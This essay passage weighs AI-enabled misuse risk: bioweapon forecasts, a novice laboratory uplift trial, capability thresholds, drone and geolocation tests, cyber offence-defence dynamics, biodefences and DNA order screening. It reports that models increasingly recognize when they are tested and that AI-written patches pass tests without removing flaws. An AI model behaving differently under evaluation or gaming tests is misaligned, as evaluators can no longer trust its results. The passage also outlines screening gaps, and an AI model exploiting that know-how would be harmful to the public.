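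Past death tolls are a poor guide as well, because a few attacks cause a large share of the deaths. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, several times as many as any earlier terrorist attack. Statisticians call a distribution like this heavy-tailed. Suppose an attack killing 10 people happens every year, one killing 100 every ten years, one killing 1,000 every century, and so on up to one killing a million every 100,000 years. Each of the six sizes accounts for an average of ten deaths a year, so the long-run average is 60. But a 50-year record would most likely contain only the two smallest sizes and show an average of about 20.

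The rate of attempts can change. Righetti cites data showing that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. Such changes are hard to predict. COVID-19 showed everyone how much damage a virus can do, yet it does not seem to have made ISIS or al-Qaeda more interested in biological weapons.

### What forecasters expect

With so little data, estimates of the risk depend heavily on expert judgement. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert estimated the risk at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. At those rates, the chance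 of at least one such epidemic over ten years would be 14 percent instead of 3 percent.

Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Taken literally, the experts' answers therefore imply a current risk of 1.5 percent a year. But people who misjudged the pace of AI may also have misjudged what a test score means for real attacks, so their estimate could be too high or too low.

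Righetti's narrower forecast covers epidemics that are caused by a lone attacker or very small group and kill at least 10,000 people. He puts the yearly chance of one at 0.15 percent. If AI could coach graduates through both the laboratory work and the planning, and nobody added new safeguards, he thinks the chance would rise to about 1 percent, with a 90 percent range from 0.15 to 13 percent. Eleven reviewers gave somewhat lower median estimates for the two cases, 0.1 and 0.6 percent.

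Other forecasts differ widely, partly because they cover different events. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports the results of an older forecasting tournament, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* includes a crowd forecast from late 2025. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) has the most recent expert figures, from May and June 2026.

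| Source | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* | An engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years | By 2030: superforecasters 0.25%, experts 1.22%. By 2050: 1.5% and 8% |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Bioengineering causes a major epidemic among people, animals or plants before 2030 | 7% |
| Saeri and colleagues | AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks cause over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm within five years | Over 10% |
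| Forecasting Research Institute | AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity | Experts: 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 |

The forecasts from RAND and from Saeri and colleagues are the least relevant to malicious individuals. A laboratory accident or a crop disease could count towards RAND's 7 percent, and a cyberattack could meet Saeri and colleagues' threshold by costing a lot of money without killing anyone. States could also cause events that count in either forecast. The 2026 forecast has a much higher threshold, but it doesn't separate misuse from harm caused by AI systems acting against their users' wishes.

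The Forecasting Research Institute now asks leading AI models the same kind of question. In September 2026 the models' median forecast was a 6 percent chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, three times the experts' figure, and individual models ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. One model had matched superforecasters on the institute's general forecasting test in July, which is some reason to take the models seriously. But nobody can yet score people's or models' forecasts of catastrophes that have not happened.

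One part of the earlier epidemic forecasts is easier to test. The rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent depends on whether an AI that does well on a virology test would also help a malicious person in a laboratory, and researchers can study that without waiting for an attack.

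## How much AI helps a malicious person with biological and other weapons

Uplift is how much AI increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with using the other resources they have, such as textbooks, search engines and videos. To measure it, researchers have to compare people who have AI with similar people who don't, because a high score on a virology test shows only what a model knows.

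### How researchers measure uplift

The cheapest way to estimate how much AI helps a malicious person is a knowledge test, in which researchers put expert-written questions to a model and mark the answers. Companies can repeat the test for every new model, but it involves no human users, so it only measures knowledge that might help such a person.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge how good it is. They can find problems that a fixed list of questions would miss. But the exercise can overstate how much help a beginner would get, because specialists can spot wrong answers and know what to ask next, which beginners often can't do.

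In a planning study, some participants write a plan for a dangerous project with AI, others write one without it, and experts grade the plans. This measures uplift in planning, but not in carrying out the plan. A laboratory trial makes the same comparison between people who do the physical work, which relies on tacit knowledge that people pick up by watching and doing. For example, a model can describe what healthy cells look like, but a beginner still has to recognize them. Laboratory trials are slow and expensive, and they have to use a harmless substitute for a weapon.

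### A trial with 153 beginners

The largest public laboratory trial so far took place in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. None had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Righetti, who made many of the estimates in the previous section, is one of the two senior authors.

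Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together resembled building a virus from its genetic code, though the virus in the trial was harmless. The organizers told them the goal of each task but gave them no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

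The main outcome, which the researchers chose in advance, was completing all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus), and almost everybody failed to do so.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

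On the core tasks, the AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The interval is so wide because only nine people finished. Experts and superforecasters had predicted success rates of 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without it, slightly more than a doubling, and the trial does not rule that out. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

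The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. It also grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

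The participants' behaviour helps explain why AI did not do more. AI users ordered their first materials sooner, but they were no more likely to order the right ones, because the models often made mistakes about DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells, the only task where the researchers checked this. Over the weeks, AI users came to think AI was less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

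The researchers expected growing cells to be hard for beginners because it depends on tacit skills such as keeping everything sterile, but more than half of the internet group managed it.

The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and never had to combine the steps into one project. But they had only 156 hours, could not study at home, and used models that are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

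### Could AI still have doubled the chance of success?

In his essay, Amodei gives a higher estimate for models of the same period. He writes that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested AI was perhaps doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. This estimate is compatible with the trial's result.

The first is statistical. A doubling lies well inside the trial's confidence interval, though a tripling on the core laboratory tasks lies outside it.

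The second is that an attack has stages the trial left out. Suppose an attacker has a 20 percent chance of producing a workable plan and obtaining what it requires, and then a 5 percent chance of succeeding in the laboratory, for an overall chance of 1 percent. If AI raises the first figure to 40 percent but makes no difference in the laboratory, the overall chance doubles to 2 percent, even though a perfect laboratory trial would show no uplift.

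Small improvements at each step of an attack can also multiply. If an attack had five independent steps and AI made each 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole attack would be 5.4 times as likely to succeed. The trial showed no sign of this, since the pooled estimate for the full core sequence was only 1.3. But the steps in the trial were not independent, because beginners who fail at one step also tend to fail at the next.

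In the illustrative figures used earlier, attacks would succeed once every ten years without any barrier. Doubling or tripling that rate would mean one success every three to five years. That increase is serious, but much smaller than the 15-fold rise in the example of the coached loner. The trial is the better evidence about beginners doing laboratory work. Amodei's figure covers more of the process, but he offers it as a rough judgement.

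### Capability thresholds

AI companies have to decide how to release a model before anyone can run a long trial with it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second International AI Safety Report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. For one of these models, Claude Opus 4, Anthropic used uplift trials, expert red-teaming and a range of knowledge tests and still could not rule out such help, according to a summary of its *System card* (2025). The companies were responding to a danger they had not ruled out, rather than one they had demonstrated, so a null result in one underpowered trial doesn't show that they were wrong.

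Anthropic now uses two thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, covers existing kinds of weapons, and the higher one, CB-2, covers novel ones. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treated the model as having reached CB-1. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, a more capable model, had not crossed CB-2.

The second judgement has become harder to make. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card (June 2026), which also covers Mythos 5, describes the decision that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 as much less clear than for earlier models. It adds that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 5, a less capable model, would give limited help to people who otherwise lack the ability, but acknowledged some uncertainty.

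Well-resourced attackers are mostly states and large organizations, which would probably get strong models whether or not everyone else had an agent. Wide access mainly changes what individuals and small groups can do, and the evidence that AI helps them a lot is weaker.

A threshold also applies to the model rather than the product most people use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. The public gets Fable, which has extra safeguards against certain biology and cybersecurity tasks.

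In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentary on new AI models, agreed with Anthropic's judgement but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. In February, he had written in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic's evaluation process was breaking down and was not on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5.

This doubt is well founded. *Section 2*, a digest by hugobowne of the system card for Mythos Preview, notes that the model got top scores on many tests, which left Anthropic to rely on judgement. Once a model answers almost everything correctly, a test cannot distinguish it from a far more capable one. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests may be a poor guide to their behaviour in use. Laboratory trials avoid the problem of top scores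 but are too slow to give much warning. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, when newer models were already on sale.

### Finding people and guiding drones

Most research on misuse concerns biology and hacking, but people can also use AI to find victims and build conventional weapons. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026) reports tests of both.

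In one test, models had to work out where a photograph was taken, using only the image. The best model's median error was 37 kilometres, compared with 151 kilometres for the top 0.01 percent of players of GeoGuessr, an online game of this kind, though the players work with different images. In another test, models used a week of people's old social media posts to work out where they lived. At least one model reliably located the homes of 8 percent of these people to within a kilometre, and most of those it located had mentioned a specific place, such as a street or a campus building.

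Anthropic points out that the effort this kind of search takes protects many people from it. The information is often public, but an analyst has to spend hours putting it together. An agent that does this work quickly helps a stalker or an assassin, and also a government that wants to identify protesters. Wide access removes the government's advantage in analysis but doesn't restore the protesters' privacy.

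The weapons tests took place entirely in simulation. Models wrote software to guide a small drone, tested it and improved it. The best model, Claude Opus 5, hit a parked, conspicuous vehicle on 80 percent of flights, but hit the target on only 20 percent across all levels of difficulty. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, hit the parked vehicle on 15 percent of flights and the target on 1.6 percent across all levels. No model consistently handled the hardest conditions.

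These tests did not measure uplift, because no people attempted the same tasks with and without AI. Anthropic also expects materials and manufacturing to remain important obstacles. But it considers the results a lower bound, since the models worked without the internet or a human partner. A precise drone might kill a political leader or a few dozen people in a crowd. Drones cannot multiply as a pathogen can, so a small group would need a great many of them to cause mass deaths.

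### From tests to attacks

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026), also from September, describes misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases include biological misuse, conventional weapons development, cyber operations, surveillance and fraud. All but one involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than its most capable ones, which shows that less capable models also attract misuse.

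Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* describes the biological cases as scientific researchers using Anthropic's models to develop such weapons. Anthropic says more cautiously in its own introduction that people tried to use Claude for malicious activity. Those attempts are evidence that people want this help, but they do not establish that anyone came close to a working weapon. The evidence on drones is firmer, because Anthropic says it found people successfully using models for work on them.

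Terrorist groups are adopting AI too. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that the jihadist group Boko Haram has made it part of its combat and daily operations. But a group can use AI without gaining the ability to kill on a new scale. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that many of the predicted threats remain hypothetical, and that terrorists have historically preferred cheap and reliable tools to sophisticated ones. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* likewise predicts that AI's effect will be cumulative rather than revolutionary, with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses.

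This scepticism applies to most groups, which want attention or territory and can get either with guns and bombs. It is less reassuring about the rare person who wants to kill everyone, because guns, though cheap and reliable, are not enough for that.

Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Juelich co-wrote with the computer scientist Stephen Casper and others, appeared in October 2026. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions, meaning predictions that events could prove wrong. In an interview, Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, asked Casper what would count as a major event. He set the bar at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, so the event could be far smaller than a catastrophe. He then described two things that he thinks people can already predict:

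- The attack will probably be biological, chemical or cyber, the areas that companies and government testers already worry about most.
- The attacker will probably use either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards.

The first prediction follows partly from the paper's scope, since the paper only considers attacks of those three types. The second is more informative, but it needs a definition of poor safeguards set in advance, because after an attack, any closed model the attacker managed to use will look badly protected.

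An attack of this size could also lead governments to take more control of AI. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to take conventional threats about as seriously as chemical, biological and nuclear ones. It warns that after a major AI-enabled attack, governments could regulate safety filters directly, order companies to collect data on users, and restrict the distribution of models.

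## Whether defenders with the same AI can keep up

If everyone has a capable agent, attackers and their targets both get better tools. Whether the targets end up safer depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to prevent or limit the damage. The best evidence comes from computer security, where both sides already use AI heavily.

### When both sides search harder

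The balance can shift even if attackers and defenders grow at the same rate. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) gives the example of a country that walls off half its border, so invaders go around the wall. If the country spends twice as much and walls off the whole border, the wall becomes far more than twice as useful.

They apply the same reasoning to software. Suppose a program contains N flaws, of which an attacker finds A and a defender finds D, each at random. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it, so the expected number of useful flaws is:

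useful flaws = A × (1 − D/N)

For a program with 100 flaws and two sides that search equally hard, this gives:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first the attacker and defender mostly find different flaws, so more searching by both gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Eventually the defender finds nearly all of them, and the attacker has almost none left. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and expect it wherever there is a limited number of weak points that a defender can eventually cover.

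The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. But the model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, when somebody still has to fix it. If defenders fix only a share f of the flaws they find, the formula becomes A × (1 − f × D/N). With equal effort, the number of flaws the attacker can use then peaks when each side has found N/(2f), which is less than N only if f is more than a half. If defenders fix less than half, extra searching by both sides keeps helping the attacker until every flaw has been found. For example, if both sides find all 100 flaws and defenders fix one in eight, the attacker can still use about 88.

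Searching for flaws is only part of computer security. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. For example, attackers choose when and whom to strike, while defenders design the networks they protect and can monitor them. He concluded that AI will strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, and that there is no single answer to which side it favors.

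### Zuckerberg's claim about cyber superintelligence

In the Meta essay, Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligence for computer security, that person could probably break into almost any system. If everyone had one, he writes, systems would be more secure than they are today, because widely deployed AI would "help harden and update every system".

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, an attacker who searches alone can use every flaw it finds, so giving both sides access is always safer than giving it only to the attacker. But it can still be more dangerous than the situation today. If each side now finds 10 of 100 flaws and AI raises both to 50, the number of flaws that the attacker has found and the defender hasn't fixed rises from 9 to 25. Universal access makes people safer than they are now only if defenders find and fix nearly every flaw.

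Zuckerberg expects defenders to keep up eventually. He says his claim will be definitively true once AI makes most of the world's code "verifiably secure", which would mean proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. Until then, he wants AI companies to lend engineers to the government and give it unfinished versions of new AI models, so that it can protect critical systems early. That would help a great deal in the model of flaw discovery. If defenders have found 90 flaws and attackers only 10, attackers are left with one useful flaw. But this would give selected defenders a head start, not give everyone equal access.

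He also points out that the AI company Hugging Face used open models to patch vulnerabilities during a recent security incident. But open models hadn't prevented the breach. Carrier Management (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took hours to breach the company in July, while a human would probably have needed weeks.

### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Attackers can exploit a software flaw until defenders have found it, reported it to the software's maintainers, written a fix, and installed the fix on the affected machines.

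AI has greatly sped up the discovery of software vulnerabilities. By 13 November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities published that year (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Another tracker counted 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searches, though Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* notes that cataloguers have also been adding old records, which inflates the total.

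VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of published flaws, a share that has held steady. At that rate, 100,000 published flaws would still include 1,400 exploited ones. The tracking site Zero Day Clock declines to calculate such a ratio because the number of published flaws has grown partly through more organizations being allowed to register them. The number of exploited flaws is more informative, and it is rising. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found 10 percent more newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while published flaws rose by 45 percent. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google, using a narrower count, found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 against 127 in all of 2025, or about two-thirds more per month.

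Reporting flaws is slower than finding them because people have to check what the AI has found. Anthropic, which at first gave its Mythos model only to selected defenders under Project Glasswing, also uses its models to search open-source software. By 2 November it had listed 37,966 possible flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94 percent of those to be real. The company says human review limits the pace, and that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report some of the flaws it has confirmed.

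Many of the reports go to volunteers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). They confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. Checking each false alarm takes time that a maintainer could have spent fixing something.

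Fixes are far behind reports of flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, against 4,866 more that the company had reported to maintainers. Anthropic's own figure is 629 fixed out of 5,087 reported. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that Anthropic's higher count of fixes includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. It also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain that firm's sharp tone.

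Even the better figure is only about one in eight, up from one in sixteen in May, when Openwall (2026) quoted Anthropic's count of 97 fixed out of 1,596 reported flaws. But over the same period, the number of reported flaws without a fix tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Many of the reports are recent, so more fixes will come. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the data fishy and complained that Anthropic would not release the details.

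A company with enough engineers can do much better. According to Krebs on Security, Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume.

AI can also write fixes, though not yet reliably. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked two leading models from earlier in 2026 to repair six serious flaws. The models rarely fixed a flaw completely without breaking something else in the program. They often closed one route to the flaw and left others open, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause.

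Releasing a fix creates a danger because attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. Google's researchers think attackers may now be using AI to do this, and they attribute the rise in exploitation to fast attacks on known flaws rather than a surge in newly discovered ones. Anthropic explains that the software industry usually waits about 45 days after a fix to publish a flaw's details, so that users can update first. That delay protects people less if an agent can work out the details from the fix.

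Attackers seem to be getting faster. Garrity found that the median time between the publication of a flaw and the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026. An adviser at the security firm Recorded Future put the average time to exploit a flaw at 24 hours, down from 72 the year before. The two figures are too different to measure the same thing, but both fell by at least a third. But Garrity also found that about 200 flaws came under attack within a month of publication, much the same as in 2024 and 2025.

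Installing fixes faster would help, and personal agents could do it for millions of people who ignore update notices. But a hospital can't update a machine in the middle of treatment, and a bad update can do as much damage as an attack. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and delaying surgeries.

### Who benefits first

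Large software companies are already benefiting from AI because they can afford the best models, have engineers to check the results, and can send fixes straight to their customers. Garrity thinks giving defenders advanced models is more likely to help them strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. He found that attackers had exploited only 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, about the same share as for other flaws. This suggests that publishing flaws found with AI hasn't led to a wave of attacks, but we can learn little from it about flaws that attackers found with AI and kept to themselves.

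People who depend on old or neglected systems are at greater risk. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) that a shortage of skilled hackers used to protect such systems, because a tailored attack on a small target wasn't worth anyone's time. An agent can attempt thousands of these attacks cheaply, and an attacker can profit even if nearly all of them fail. The defender of each small system still has to find the time and money to repair it.

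In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview and found a real jump in its ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in its ability to find them. Defenders can use working exploits to check which flaws matter, but attackers can immediately use exploits for known flaws against anyone who hasn't installed the fix.

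Even if everyone has an agent, owners still have to secure the systems that keep people alive. A patient's agent can secure the patient's phone, but it has no authority to repair the hospital's network or the local waterworks.

None of this shows that a lone attacker with an agent could cause a catastrophe. A third of the exploited flaws in Garrity's data were in software for running websites, and attacks on websites rarely kill anyone. Amodei thinks cyberattacks are much less likely than biological ones to kill on a large scale, and sees some hope that well-funded defenders could keep up with AI attackers or even get ahead. The 2026 figures are compatible with that hope, but they suggest attackers could benefit for some time before most defenders catch up.

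### Why biology is harder to defend

Protecting people from a pathogen takes longer than fixing software, which a company can update on millions of computers overnight. Amodei argues that biology favours the attacker because a pathogen spreads by itself, while people have to organize detection, vaccination and treatment across whole populations. Unless they do this extremely quickly, much of the damage happens before they can respond. He therefore expects defences to help only to a limited extent for now, and would rely mainly on preventing attacks.

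If infections in an outbreak double every week, 100 cases become about 2 million in 100 days. Noticing the outbreak three weeks earlier means responding to one-eighth as many cases. If infections doubled every three or four days, the outbreak would reach the same size in about half the time.

A good agent doesn't remove these delays. It might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but people would still have to test, manufacture and administer it. Garfinkel and Dafoe's reasoning is also less reassuring here, because defenders can hope to find nearly every flaw in a program but cannot prepare a separate vaccine for every pathogen that someone might make. They would do better with defences that work against many pathogens at once.

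### Defences that need no control over AI

Amodei lists possible defences, including early detection, air disinfection, better protective equipment and faster vaccines. None requires monitoring how people use their agents. They would also help against natural pandemics and laboratory accidents, so they would be worth having even if malicious users turned out to be a small problem.

Sewage testing is a promising way to detect outbreaks early. Italian scientists found traces of the COVID-19 virus in sewage collected in Milan and Turin on 18 December 2019, about two months before doctors identified the country's first locally acquired case. But the scientists tested those samples later, when they knew which virus to look for. Catching an unknown pathogen in time would require routine sequencing of all the genetic material in a sample, and officials willing to act on an ambiguous result.

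Air disinfection works even before anyone notices an outbreak. If each infected person infects 1.5 others on average, preventing just over a third of those infections would make the outbreak shrink. If each infects three others, it takes just over two-thirds. Far-UVC lamps, which use short-wavelength ultraviolet light, may be able to prevent some of these infections in occupied rooms. Eadie and colleagues (2022) found that the lamps cut the amount of live bacteria in the air of a room-sized chamber by more than 98 percent. But a chamber is very different from a school full of children. The lamps also can't prevent infections in places that don't have them, and installing them in most shared buildings would take years.

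Good masks also work against pathogens nobody has identified yet, if people have them. In March 2020 the US health department said its stockpile held about 1 percent of the masks the country would need in a full-blown pandemic. Reusable respirators would ease that shortage because each one lasts for months, but governments would have to buy them in advance and get essential workers to wear them properly.

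Vaccine development has become much faster, but it is still too slow for a rapidly spreading attack. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and the first authorizations of fully tested vaccines came in December. By then governments had reported about 1.5 million deaths. In 2021 the G7 countries backed a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days of recognizing a new pandemic threat. Since then the United States has partly moved in the opposite direction. In August 2025 its health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type that scientists can redesign fastest.

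So the obstacles are mostly money, manufacturing and political will rather than a lack of ideas. Loyal agents may not help much with those. An agent can buy its user a respirator, but it has little reason to spend the user's money on clean air in public buildings or sewage monitoring, which benefit everyone, including people who don't pay. Checks on DNA orders would still be useful, because they could stop some attacks before these defences were needed.

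### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has turned this approach into a broader programme. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed "d/acc", in which the d can stand for defensive, decentralized or democratic. He wants people to speed up technologies that make defence easier, such as secure software, clean air and better ways of checking information. He argues that if ordinary people can protect themselves, nobody needs to decide who is trustworthy enough to hold power. He points to Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer and so helped it stay free and decentralized.

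One difficulty for defensive acceleration is that many technologies can be used for both attack and defense. A tool that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first, and a state that could shoot down every incoming missile might feel safer about launching its own. Clean indoor air is much closer to purely defensive. Defensive acceleration is therefore a more convincing reason to fund particular projects than to speed up AI in general.

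Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine proposed a related programme in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). The title refers to the resource curse, in which rulers who live off oil revenue have little reason to invest in their people. Drago and Laine fear that AI could similarly leave companies and governments with less reason to look after people, because they would no longer need human workers. They propose to "avert, diffuse, democratize": use technology to protect the world against AI catastrophes, get AI that serves its users into ordinary people's hands, and strengthen institutions so that people keep political power even when their labour is worth less.

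The order matters because Drago and Laine worry that fear of catastrophe will persuade governments to put AI under the control of a few institutions, which would make the curse worse. Better defences would weaken the case for doing that. They are trying to weaken premise 4 above, that preventing intolerable harms requires someone to restrict agents.

A company can release a model to the whole world in a day, while cleaning the air in a country's schools and hospitals could take a decade. People would be exposed in the meantime. Delaying AI's spread until the defences are ready would avoid this, but someone would need the power to enforce the delay.

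Buterin has acknowledged this. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025) he suggested making AI developers and users legally liable for harm. In case that failed, he considered a stronger measure that would let large AI chips keep running only if three international bodies approved them every week. In an emergency, withholding approval could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two, giving people time to prepare. The bodies would have to approve all the chips or none, so they could not switch off a rival's chips and keep their own running. That would limit favouritism, but the three bodies would still hold a veto over most of the world's most powerful AI.

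## Controlling materials instead of agents

A person who wants to release a pathogen needs DNA, cells, equipment and somewhere to work, as well as advice, and companies sell most of these things. Governments could therefore restrict the supplies and leave everyone's agent unrestricted. Unlike Buterin's plan for AI chips, this would give nobody a veto over AI, and it would still apply to someone running an open-weight model at home.

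### Zuckerberg's proposal and Amodei's reply

In the Meta essay, Zuckerberg asks governments to focus first on "limiting the physical production and distribution of harmful materials". He expects physical components to be easier to control than knowledge. This is plausible because anyone can copy a file a million times a day, while a supplier has to make each piece of DNA and ship it to an address.

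Amodei also wants a law requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders, but he calls screening "a complement to guardrails on AI systems, not a substitute". In the earlier example, where two barriers together let 5 percent of attacks through, removing the second would raise that to 20 percent.

The two men disagree less than this suggests, since Zuckerberg also wants laboratories to keep reducing biological risks in their models. They differ mainly on how far society can rely on controls on materials.

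How well controlling materials works depends on the attacker. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarizes a RAND report which found that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone person with little training, but mostly won't stop a state or a well-funded group. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, bought its chemicals through companies it had set up. The finding is fairly good news for wide access to agents, which mainly changes what lone people can do. But it concerns restricting information as well as materials, which is closer to Amodei's position than to Zuckerberg's.

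### How suppliers screen an order

Biologists order DNA online by sending a supplier a string of letters. According to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, private groups developed the first screening software in the mid-2000s, for suppliers to use voluntarily. A careful supplier now goes through four steps:

1. **Customer check.** The supplier confirms who the buyer is and whether they have a plausible use for the DNA. For dangerous sequences, US health department guidance, described in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, recommends verifying everyone who will receive the material.
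2. **Sequence comparison.** Software compares the order with a list of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
3. **Human review.** If the software finds a match, a specialist works out what the sequence does and may ask the customer to explain the order.
4. **Refusal or report.** The supplier fills the order, turns it down or tells the authorities.

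The new American standard applies to DNA orders of 50 letters or more. DNA has four letters, so there are about 10^30 possible sequences of that length, and an exact match is almost never a coincidence. The third step needs a person because a match can still be innocent. Dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless relatives, and vaccine researchers have good reasons to order parts of a pathogen.

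Checking sequences against a list of known threats works badly when a sequence differs from a listed one but does the same thing. ScholarPeer describes an experiment in which open-source protein-design software produced variants that screening tools did not reliably catch. The researchers then fixed the gap, but a better design tool could produce variants that the updated screening misses.

### The 1918 influenza test

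Amodei cites a test in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. MIT researchers Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt ran the test with the FBI's approval and made it public in 2024. They ordered lightly disguised pieces of the virus's genome on behalf of an organization that did no laboratory work, and did not ask any supplier for a complete virus.

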